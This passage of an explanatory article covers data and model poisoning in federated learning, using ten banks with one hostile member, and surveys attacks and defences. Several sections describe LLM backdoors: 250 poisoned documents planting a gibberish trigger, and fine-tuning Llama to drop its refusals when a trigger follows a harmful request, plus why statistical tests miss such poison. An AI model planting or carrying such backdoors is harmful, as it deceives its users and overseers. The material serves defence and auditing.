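| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures come from the paper's introduction. A later section gives different losses for FEMNIST, about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning. The CIFAR-10 figure for model poisoning is odd, because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client. Presumably an attacker was present in the simulation only occasionally.

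The attacks do little because the server picks only a few clients in each round. For FEMNIST it picked 50, so with 0.01% of clients compromised, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker. But under plain averaging, a single attacker can wreck the model, because nothing stops it from multiplying its update by an enormous number. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so the model poisoning figures partly reflect how far training had come before an attacker first appeared. A server would get that accuracy only if it kept the earlier model and noticed that the later one was worse.

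The results with simple defences are more convincing. With a norm bound or either of two more elaborate rules, the attacks reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point at practical shares of compromised clients, and by less than one point in most settings even with 1% of clients compromised. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending poisoned updates, the model with a norm bound lost less than five points. Limiting the number of records per client also made data poisoning almost harmless.

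An attacker who knows more may do more damage. Some attacks in the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker can see the honest parties' updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues give their attacker only the data on the compromised devices, because they consider access to every client's data impractical.

#### When the client is a bank

Shejwalkar and colleagues also simulated training among 50 organisations and found that data poisoning had no effect, even with plain averaging. But they assumed that the false records came from an organisation's users, such as a bank's customers. They did not consider organisations that manipulate their own updates, because doing so would risk breach of contract and criminal liability.

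That assumption excludes the hostile bank. Some of their tests concentrated the false records in a few organisations, which is closer to the case of a bank with a bad file, but one bank in 50 is a much smaller share than one in ten. For phones, they note that their data poisoning attack becomes effective against a norm bound when about 10% of clients are compromised. The hostile bank is one of ten, which is also 10%, and it takes part in every round.

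The paper by Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore only weakly supports the remark in the slides. Its main argument depends on the attacker being a tiny share of thousands or millions of participants, whereas Chang and colleagues tested HOLMES with two to ten parties. The attackers that Shejwalkar and colleagues tested also flipped labels or rewrote updates, rather than making the small perturbations that the slides describe.

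### Why flipped labels are outvoted

Even a tenth of the data may do little untargeted harm if the attack is crude. Suppose the hostile bank flips all 20,000 labels and no test stops it. If its customers resemble everyone else's, a group in which a share r of honest customers accept the offer will have this acceptance rate in the pool:

0.9r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.1 + 0.8r

When a tenth of the labels are wrong, a true rate of 30% becomes 34% in the pooled data, and a true rate of 70% becomes 66%. The pooled rate is still above one half exactly when the true rate is, so a model that learns each group's rate and predicts the more likely outcome will make the same predictions as it would with correct labels.

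The predicted probabilities do change, but measuring accuracy would not reveal it. If the banks call everyone with a predicted chance above 20%, they will start calling customers whose true chance is 15%, because the model now predicts 22%.

### Three per cent of a spam filter's training data

An attacker who chooses records carefully can do much more harm than one who flips labels. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, measured evasion and damage in the same experiment. They added poisoned records equal to 3% of the clean ones, ran a filter that removed the most unusual 5% of each class, and trained a linear classifier on the rest.

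They tried five filters. Two measured how far a record lies from the centre of its class, one of them only along the line between the two class centres. The other three flagged records that a trained model fits badly, records outside the data's main directions of variation, and records far from their nearest neighbours. The attacker knew the clean data, the test data and the training method, but had to get past all five filters because it did not know which one the defender would use.

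| Dataset | Clean training records | Poisoned records | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (spam) | 4,137 | 124 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 750 | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish (pictures of dogs and fish) | 1,800 | 54 | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s and 7s) | 13,007 | 390 | 0.7% | Almost unchanged |

Older attacks that ignored the defences all failed against these filters. The new attacks work partly by placing the poisoned records close together, so that each has near neighbours and looks normal. Koh and colleagues prove that this does not weaken an attack on common linear classifiers if the filter's limits are fixed and have a suitable shape. Any model that many different poisoned records could produce can then also be produced with copies of just two, one from each class.

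The second idea is to work backwards from a bad model. The attacker finds *decoy parameters*, which do badly on the test data but fit the clean training data fairly well, and then looks for records that would make training produce those parameters. On the Enron data, this took 27 seconds to reach an error of 17%, while an attack that improved its records step by step took 286 minutes.

Distributional tests might do better than these filters. Each email in a cluster of 124 nearly identical ones looks normal on its own, but together they form a spike in the joint distribution. The defender could see the spike in a table only if a cell were small enough to isolate the cluster, which is hard to arrange because the Enron data have 5,116 word counts per email. A kernel test might detect the spike, but Koh and colleagues did not try one.

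The hostile bank would also struggle to fit this attack within its allowance. To match the 3%, it would have to poison about 5,800 of its 20,000 records, or 29% of its file. With a tolerance margin of 0.05, it can be sure of passing only if it poisons no more than 1,000, which is 0.5% of the pool. That could still do considerable damage, since poisoning 1% of the Enron data raised the error to 13%. But the Enron spam filter had more features than training emails, which makes it easier for a model to fit planted records. The banks have 200,000 records and five columns, so poisoning would probably change their model less.

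Koh and colleagues warn against stronger regularisation as a defence. Penalising large parameters more heavily limits the influence of any single record, but it can make the attack worse because the model becomes less able to fit the few poisoned records without changing its predictions everywhere else.

### 250 documents in 260 billion tokens

Researchers who poisoned language models also used to measure the attacker's strength as a percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share.

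They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more text. At the standard ratio of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, the largest got 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to train the models to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

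The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Success was measured by the increase in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 meant visibly broken text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in the poisoned models.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the model still refused, and it did about as well on standard benchmarks as a model fine-tuned on clean data.

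Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complicated ones may need more poisoned examples. Another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, gradually weakened with further training on clean text. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later safety training that commercial models go through.

#### Why no overall test would notice

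The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the text for the largest model. If the clean documents are equally long, there are about 155 million of them. By the earlier formula for thinly spread changes, k poisoned records among N can add as little as this to Pearson's χ² statistic:

4 · N · (k/N)² = 4k²/N

For 250 documents among 155 million, the result is 0.0016. Even for a table with only two cells, the statistic averages 1 on honest data, with a standard deviation of 1.4. In the worst case, an identity test would need hundreds of billions of documents to detect a shift this small.

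The formula also shows why a larger corpus makes detection harder if 250 poisoned documents are always enough. Doubling the clean text then halves the trace they leave. If the attacker instead has to poison a fixed percentage, k grows with N and the poison becomes easier to detect.

The worst case assumes that poison is spread evenly, but real poison may be concentrated. If a table had a cell for documents that contain the trigger, that cell's expected count would be 0 and its observed count 250. But the defender does not know the trigger, and no table could have a cell for every possible phrase. Inspecting documents one at a time is more promising. A filter for unreadable text might well remove hundreds of random tokens in a row, although it would be less useful against the German backdoor, whose poisoned documents contain normal sentences.

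### How much honest data contradicts the poison

The number of records an attacker needs depends largely on how many honest records cover the same cases. Suppose the ten banks' pool contains five widowed students aged 83, one of whom accepted the offer. If the hostile bank invents 50 more who all accepted, the group's acceptance rate rises from 20% to 93% (51 of 55). With twice as many honest records, the pool would contain ten such customers and two acceptances, and the same 50 invented records would still raise the rate to 87%. If a trigger phrase never appears in honest text, no honest record contradicts the poison, however large the corpus. This probably helps explain why the number of poisoned records needed stays nearly constant as the corpus grows.

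The attack on divorced, retired customers is harder. The pool has about 4,000 of them, and 30% accept. Fifty invented refusals lower the rate only to 29.6%. Using the hostile bank's whole allowance of 1,000 records to invent refusals in this group would lower it to 24%. An untargeted attack needs the most records because it has to outweigh honest data everywhere. The exception is when the model has so many features that a few well-placed records can change it.

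These figures are for a model that learns a separate rate for each group. In a simple logistic regression, every widowed customer and every student affects the prediction for widowed students, so the 50 records would change that prediction less and the predictions for everyone else slightly more.

The usual checks are also unlikely to detect the backdoor. If the model gets all five real customers wrong, its accuracy on the 200,000 records falls by at most 0.0025 percentage points. If the 50 records fall into a cell of the 72-cell table where 300 customers are expected, they add about 8 to Pearson's statistic. A test at the 0.05 level with no margin then rejects the file about 17% of the time. With a margin of 0.05, the file passes easily.

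#### Backdoors in federated models

Shejwalkar and colleagues also write, in the appendix of *Back to the Drawing Board*, that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor in a federated model despite state-of-the-art defences, but has no effect as an untargeted attack, even without a defence. They describe two earlier attacks on plain averaging. In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues used a single attacker to make the model misclassify one chosen input every time. In 2020, Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model that predicts the next word, and it worked more than 90% of the time.

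Zhang and colleagues' benchmark describes later attacks designed to leave even less to detect. An *edge-case backdoor* uses inputs that rarely occur in training or test data, such as the widowed student aged 83. A *distributed backdoor* splits the trigger among several colluding parties, so each party's data contain only one piece. The attacker shows the model the complete trigger after training. *Neurotoxin* confines the attack to parameters that honest updates seldom change, so later honest training is less likely to erase it.

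Several organisations could also fine-tune a language model together on their own instructions and answers. Souly and colleagues report that Wan and colleagues showed in 2023 that 100 poisoned examples could give chosen phrases a negative meaning in Google's T5 language model. If ten firms contributed 10,000 examples each and one firm's data contained all 100 poisoned examples, they would make up 1% of that firm's data and 0.1% of the total. By the formula above, they would add as little as 4 to that firm's χ² statistic.

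The count may differ in a federated system, because Souly and colleagues put all the examples into one training run. With ten equal firms, averaging reduces the hostile firm's update to a tenth of its size, but the firm can train on its poisoned examples again in every round. Souly and colleagues also suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned examples. In federated training, those steps would all take place at the hostile firm, and averaging would interrupt them after each round.

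### Putting a ceiling on the damage

A defender can try to prove that the poison cannot do much harm, instead of trying to find it. In 2017, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang published a method that gives an upper limit on the average loss after any attack whose records pass a given filter. Koh and colleagues built on this method a year later.

Let ε be the number of poisoned records divided by the number of honest ones. Let L_c(θ) be the average loss of a model θ on the honest records and L_p(θ) its average loss on the poisoned ones. Training produces the model θ̂ with the lowest total loss. Now take any fixed model θ*, and let M be its largest possible loss on a record that the filter lets through. Leaving out regularisation:

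L_c(θ̂) ≤ L_c(θ̂) + ε · L_p(θ̂) ≤ L_c(θ*) + ε · L_p(θ*) ≤ L_c(θ*) + ε · M

The first step holds because losses are never negative, the second because θ̂ has the lowest total loss, and the third by the definition of M. The method then searches for the θ* that gives the lowest ceiling.

Suppose the banks find a model with an average loss of 0.10 on honest records and a largest possible loss of 4. They use the hinge loss, which is at least 1 for every wrong prediction, so any upper bound on the average loss is also an upper bound on the error rate.

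| Poisoned records in the pool of 200,000 | ε | Ceiling on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 12% |
| 5,800 | 0.03 | 22% |
| 20,000 | 0.11 | 54% |

The ceiling is useful only if the poisoned share is small, which distributional tests can help ensure. Range checks and outlier filters keep M down by limiting the features. Without any limit, one record could have an enormous loss and the ceiling would be useless.

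The guarantee also depends on several conditions:

- Training has to find the model with the lowest loss. This is realistic for linear classifiers but not for large neural networks.
- The honest training records have to resemble the customers for whom the banks will use the model.
- The poison must not distort the filter itself. With poison equal to 30% of the clean data, Steinhardt and colleagues moved the class centres that their filter used and raised the error on MNIST-1-7 by 39 percentage points.
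- Someone has to estimate the loss on honest records, although nobody knows for certain which records are honest.

The method showed that no attack using a small share of poison could do much harm on MNIST-1-7 if the defender used both filters based on class centres. Its guarantee for Dogfish was weaker. The 2018 attacks are consistent with this, since they barely affected MNIST-1-7 and did most of their damage on the Enron and IMDB data.

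A limit on the average error does not protect small groups. Divorced, retired customers make up 2% of the pool, so the model could be wrong about every one of them and still have an average error below 12%.

Later methods give a separate guarantee for each prediction. The ten banks could, for example, form five pairs, train one model per pair and let the five models vote. The hostile bank can corrupt only one model. If at least four models agree about a customer, changing one vote cannot reverse the result. This also holds for rare customers and for inputs with a trigger, and the banks do not have to know which model is corrupt. However, accuracy falls because each model learns from 40,000 records instead of 200,000. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared two certified methods from 2021 on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients. Plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy without an attack, while a method that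 combines several models reached 74.2% and one designed against backdoors reached 64.1%.

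## What to do with a flagged contribution

A rejection shows that a bank's data differ from the reference by more than the banks agreed to allow, but not why. Unusual customers, a faulty export or an attack can each cause one.

Suppose the ten banks have screened their files. One file failed the range check because its ages were in months, and the bank corrected it. The banks then ran 20 distributional tests on each file, at a significance level of 0.00025 to correct for the 200 tests. One honest bank had a t-value of 2.6 for age, which is above the ordinary limit of 1.96 but below the corrected limit of 3.66, so it passed.

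For the joint test, the banks used a table of 72 cells and a reference published by an industry association. They allowed a total variation distance of 0.05, which meant rejecting files with a measured distance above 0.09. Eight files passed and two failed. Grouped by age and outcome, the two failures look like this:

| | Reference | Seaside bank | Hostile bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60, accepted | 9% | 15% | 1.5% |
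| Over 60, refused | 21% | 35% | 28.5% |
| 60 or under, accepted | 10.5% | 7.5% | 18% |
| 60 or under, refused | 59.5% | 42.5% | 52% |
| **Distance from the reference** | | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The hostile bank has changed 1,500 acceptances among its older customers to refusals, and 1,500 refusals among its younger customers to acceptances. Tests of single features miss these changes because 30% of its customers are still over 60 and 19.5% still accept. The other banks don't yet know which of the two banks is hostile, and if they excluded the file furthest from the reference, they would exclude the honest bank's file.

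### Finding out why a file differs

The banks should first look for a recording error, because this is cheap to check and accuses nobody. Many errors leave a recognisable pattern. For a bank with the same age mix as the reference, the acceptance rates would be:

| What happened | Over 60 | 60 or under |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 15% |
| The outcome column slipped down a row | 19.5% | 19.5% |
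| The bank swapped yes and no | 70% | 85% |
| The bank counted only customers who kept the product for three months | 24% | 12% |
| The hostile bank's changes | 5% | 25.7% |

The second row assumes that the file isn't sorted by age, and the fourth assumes that a fifth of customers in each group cancel. If the bank finds an error, it can load a corrected file, but the other banks should draw new random tests and limit the number of corrections. Otherwise, a hostile bank could keep changing its file until it passed.

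The next possibility is that the flagged bank serves a different population. Once the banks adjust for age, the seaside bank's acceptance rates match the reference, so its age mix explains the whole difference. Census figures for the town could confirm that it has many pensioners. The banks should make few such adjustments, since enough of them could explain away almost any difference.

A bank may also define a feature differently, as in the three-month example. The banks can fix this by agreeing on definitions and sharing the code that applies them. *Federated machine learning for predicting acute kidney injury in critically ill patients* describes how five hospitals in Taiwan did this. One hospital wrote the rules for cleaning the data and defining the features, then gave the others a program to process their records.

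The banks should consider hostile intent only when these explanations fail, and they need evidence from outside the file to establish it. In the hostile bank's file, 1,500 of the 5,700 refusals by customers over 60 are false, or 26%. An auditor who checks 20 of these refusals at random has a 99.8% chance of finding at least one false record. The auditor should also telephone the customers, because the bank controls its own paperwork.

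A single employee could have changed the records, so false records don't prove that the bank's management ordered the changes. But an accident is unlikely to reverse the relationship between age and outcome while leaving both totals unchanged.

### Excluding, weighting or repairing a file

Excluding a file removes every poisoned record in it, but also every honest one. If the banks exclude the hostile file, the pooled acceptance rate for customers over 60 rises from 27.7% to the correct 30%.

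Giving the file half its normal weight raises the rate only to 28.8%. Weighting is a compromise for cases where the banks can't tell whether a file is honest, and it works best if they have something reliable to base the weights on. Konstantinov and Lampert's 2019 method learns from a weighted combination of all the datasets, but it needs a subset of data known to be trustworthy. *ProDiGy* (2025) scores reliability by how close the parties' updates are to one another, and FLARE does much the same with their models' representations.

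Dropping suspect records works well when each bad record is recognisable, such as a duplicate or a retired customer aged 9. It works badly here because the file has 1,500 more refusals by older customers than the reference predicts, but nothing distinguishes the false ones from the real ones. If the banks deleted 1,500 of these refusals at random, the table would look closer to the reference, but they would remove only about 395 false records and leave 1,105.

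The banks can also use a training method that tolerates some bad parties, such as taking the median of each parameter instead of the average. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* describes a test with four medical centres, one of which supplied data poisoned with noise. In the worst case, plain averaging made the model useless, with errors at the other three centres of 504 to 841 Hounsfield units, the scale used in CT scans. With the median, the error often fell back to what it was without an attack.

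However, heavy noise is a crude attack, and the median does much worse when honest parties' data differ. One remedy is to average each update with its nearest neighbours before applying a robust rule, which makes honest updates more alike. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) reports that this makes most robust rules optimal for uneven data.

### Comparing the files in pairs

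Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, filter whole datasets by asking how differently they would judge the same model. Their measure is the *discrepancy* between two datasets:

d(Sᵢ, Sⱼ) = max over models h of |error of h on Sᵢ − error of h on Sⱼ|

The maximum covers every model that training could produce. If the discrepancy is small, training on one dataset instead of the other can do little harm. Distances such as MMD do not guarantee this.

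Suppose the banks' model uses only the two age groups. The rule "over-60s accept, everyone else refuses" is wrong for 31.5% of the reference, 42.5% of the seaside bank's customers and 46.5% of the hostile bank's. No other rule gives a larger difference from the reference, so the discrepancy is 0.11 for the seaside bank and 0.15 for the hostile bank. The hostile bank is therefore the more suspicious of the two by discrepancy, although the seaside bank was by total variation distance.

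The filter needs no outside reference:

1. Compute the discrepancy between every pair of files, which makes 45 pairs for ten banks.
2. Trust a file if its discrepancy from at least half of the others is below a threshold.
3. Pool the trusted files and train on them as usual.

A trusted file must be close to at least one file from an honest contributor, because hostile contributors are a minority. It may still contain some poisoned data, but too little to change any model's error by much.

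Konstantinov and colleagues prove that the resulting model's error exceeds the best possible error by at most about:

1/√(km) + α/√m

Here k is the number of honest parties, m the number of records per party and α the share of corrupt parties. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors and applies to many common kinds of model. With nine honest banks and one hostile bank, it gives 0.0031. A bank that trained alone on its 20,000 records would get 1/√m, or 0.0071. Honest banks can therefore gain from joint training even if one participant is hostile.

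The theorem requires more than half of the parties to be honest and their records to be independent samples from the same distribution. The corrupt parties may collude and see all the honest data. The filter doesn't require the number of corrupt parties as an input.

The banks must keep the files separate until they have filtered them. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that no method that merges the files first can be fully robust. With one bank in ten corrupt, there are cases where a perfect model exists, but learning from the merged data gives an error above 1.4% with a probability of more than 5%, however many records there are. They also show that if the share of corrupt parties stays the same, adding parties isn't enough to bring the error down to the best possible level, and each party has to supply more records.

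The seaside bank breaks the assumption of a single distribution. Its discrepancy of 0.11 is lower than the hostile bank's, but if the hostile bank had changed only 240 outcomes, its own discrepancy would be at most 0.012. Any threshold that excluded the hostile bank's file would then exclude the seaside bank too.

### Filtering thousands of batches

Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, made the problem of untrusted batches practical to compute. Their filter estimates the proportions in a table when some batches of records are bad. It looks for a set of cells, such as all those for customers over 60, whose total share varies more between batches than chance would explain. It then gives each batch a score:

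- The score is 0 if the batch's share for those cells is within 3√(ln(6e/β)/n) of the median share.
- Otherwise, the score is the square of the difference from the median.

The filter deletes batches at random, with probability proportional to their scores, until the total score is low. It then looks for another suspicious set of cells. If the honest batches behave as expected, each deleted batch has at least a 95% chance of being bad.

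With 20,000 records and one bad batch in ten, the limit is 4.8 percentage points, so it acts much like the banks' tolerance margin. The seaside bank's share of customers over 60 is 20 points above the median, which gives it a score of 0.04. The hostile bank's share is normal, so it scores 0 on age. It scores above 0 only on sets of cells that include the outcome, such as "over 60 and refused".

Jain and Orlitsky prove a guarantee for up to 40% bad batches and ran simulations with up to 49%. In the simulations that varied this share, the tables had 200 cells and each batch had 1,000 records. For each setting, they tried attacks at several distances from the true distribution and reported the worst result. Distant batches were easy to detect and very close ones did little harm, so the most damaging attacks were in between. When few batches were bad, the filter did about as well as an estimator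 that knew which ones they were. As the share of bad batches grew, the filter's error rose roughly in proportion, but the estimate was still good at 49%.

Those simulations used 80,000 good batches. The theorem also requires many batches, on the order of D/(β² log(1/β)), where D is the number of cells and β is the fraction of batches that are bad. With 72 cells and a tenth of the batches bad, this is about 3,100 times an unspecified constant. The filter therefore suits a large collection of phones or sensors much better than it suits ten banks.

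### When the filter removes a minority

An honest party is most likely to be flagged when it serves an unusual population. Suppose one of ten hospitals treats 4,000 of the pool's 5,000 patients with sickle cell disease. Its records differ from the other hospitals', so it fails the test. Excluding it would remove 80% of the data on that disease, and overall accuracy might not reflect the loss.

Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) describe the same problem in defences that screen model updates.

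Doing without a filter can also harm minorities, because poisoned data can make a model discriminate. Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *FLEA*, designed a filter to prevent this. They measure fairness by the gap between two groups, such as men and women, in the share of people for whom the model predicts a positive outcome. For every pair of datasets, they add up three numbers:

- the discrepancy
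- the *disparity*, which is the largest difference between the gaps that any one model has on the two datasets
- the *disbalance*, which is the difference in the relative size of the groups

FLEA then ranks each dataset by its distance from the others and keeps those that are close to a majority. Iofinova and colleagues tested it on US census data split by state into 51 sources. The table shows the worst accuracy and fairness across the eleven kinds of manipulation they tried. A fairness of 100% means there is no gap between men and women.

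| Bad sources out of 51 | No filter: accuracy, fairness | FLEA: accuracy, fairness | Clean sources only: accuracy, fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74.4%, 93.4% | 75.4%, 99.4% | 75.2%, 99.5% |
| 15 | 72.9%, 80.1% | 75.4%, 99.5% | 75.3%, 99.7% |
| 25 | 58.2%, 73.9% | 74.0%, 94.2% | 75.1%, 99.6% |

The 2020 filter by Konstantinov and colleagues had no noticeable effect on these data. Iofinova and colleagues attribute this to its strict thresholds, which let it remove sources only when it has a lot of data.

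FLEA has the opposite weakness, because it can discard good sources along with the bad ones. With the settings in these experiments, it kept 26 of the 51 sources, so when only five were bad, it discarded at least 20 good ones. With ten banks, the same rule would keep six. If the banks were sure that only one was hostile, they could set FLEA to keep nine, but it might drop the seaside bank rather than the hostile one.

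The fairness scores compare men with women, so they don't show how well the model works for people in the discarded states. The theorem behind FLEA also applies only if each honest source's total variation distance from the target distribution is less than 1/18 of the smaller group's share of the population, which is at most 0.028. The seaside bank's distance is 0.20, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

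### Letting the banks' models vote

SafeNet limits each party to one vote instead of judging its files. Each bank trains a model on 90% of its own records, then secret-shares the model and the other 10% with the MPC servers. The servers test every model on the combined held-back records and remove the models with low accuracy. The remaining models vote on each new customer.

As in the earlier example of five voting models, one hostile bank can't overturn a clear majority. Chaudhari and colleagues also prove that the vote is right with high probability if the number of hostile parties is at most:

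m(1 − 2p) / (2(1 − p))

Here m is the number of parties and p is the highest error rate of any honest model. A group of ten banks can tolerate three hostile members if p is 20%, but only one if p is 40%. The proof assumes that the honest models make their mistakes independently, which is optimistic because some customers are hard for every model to predict.

In an experiment where ten parties, one of them hostile, trained on pictures of clothing, a backdoor worked every time on a jointly trained model and never on SafeNet. A targeted attack on pictures that were already hard to classify succeeded 32% of the time on SafeNet, down from 100% on the joint model. Training SafeNet was 39 times faster than training one model in a four-party MPC system, but each prediction took 26 milliseconds instead of 3.5.

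Voting doesn't solve the problem of minorities. Chaudhari and colleagues say that the accuracy check removes models from poisoned parties and from parties with unrepresentative data. Even if the model from the hospital with the sickle cell patients passes the check, the other nine models can outvote it on the disease that hospital knows best. When the parties' data are extremely uneven, the accuracy of the whole ensemble falls. The parties can discover this early, because training takes little computation, and switch to another method.

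### The banks' decisions

The banks keep the seaside bank at full weight. Its acceptance rates match the reference in both age groups, and census figures explain its age mix. Excluding it would remove 10,000 of the 58,000 honest records for customers over 60, or 17%. The banks record the reason for the exception, and they check the finished model's accuracy separately for the seaside bank's customers.

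They exclude the hostile bank's whole file. Its acceptance rate for customers over 60 is 25 percentage points below the reference. The allowed margin is two points, and the excess is about 39 standard errors. The follow-up tests add a few comparisons to the original 200, but no reasonable correction for multiple comparisons would change this result. A new export gives the same figures, the definitions match, and the auditor finds false refusals.

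The banks can exclude the file without proving intent, because false records harm the model whoever made them. They don't try to repair the file either, because a bank that falsified the outcomes may also have planted a backdoor that the tests can't detect.

If the banks also want protection against poison within the margin in the eight files that passed, they can let several models vote.

### A checklist for an auditor

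Someone who audits such a screening could check the following:

- Did the parties fix the tests, margins and significance levels before they saw any results?
- How many tests did they run, including follow-up tests, and how did they correct for the number?
- Did the joint tests include the outcome, and how many altered records would each test have detected?
- Who supplied the reference, and does it include the unusual groups that some parties serve?
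- What ties the data that passed the tests to the data or updates used in training?
- What evidence supports the reason given for each flag, and did the party have a chance to reply?
- How many corrected files did the parties accept, and did they draw new tests each time?
- How accurate is the final model for the customers or patients of each excluded party?
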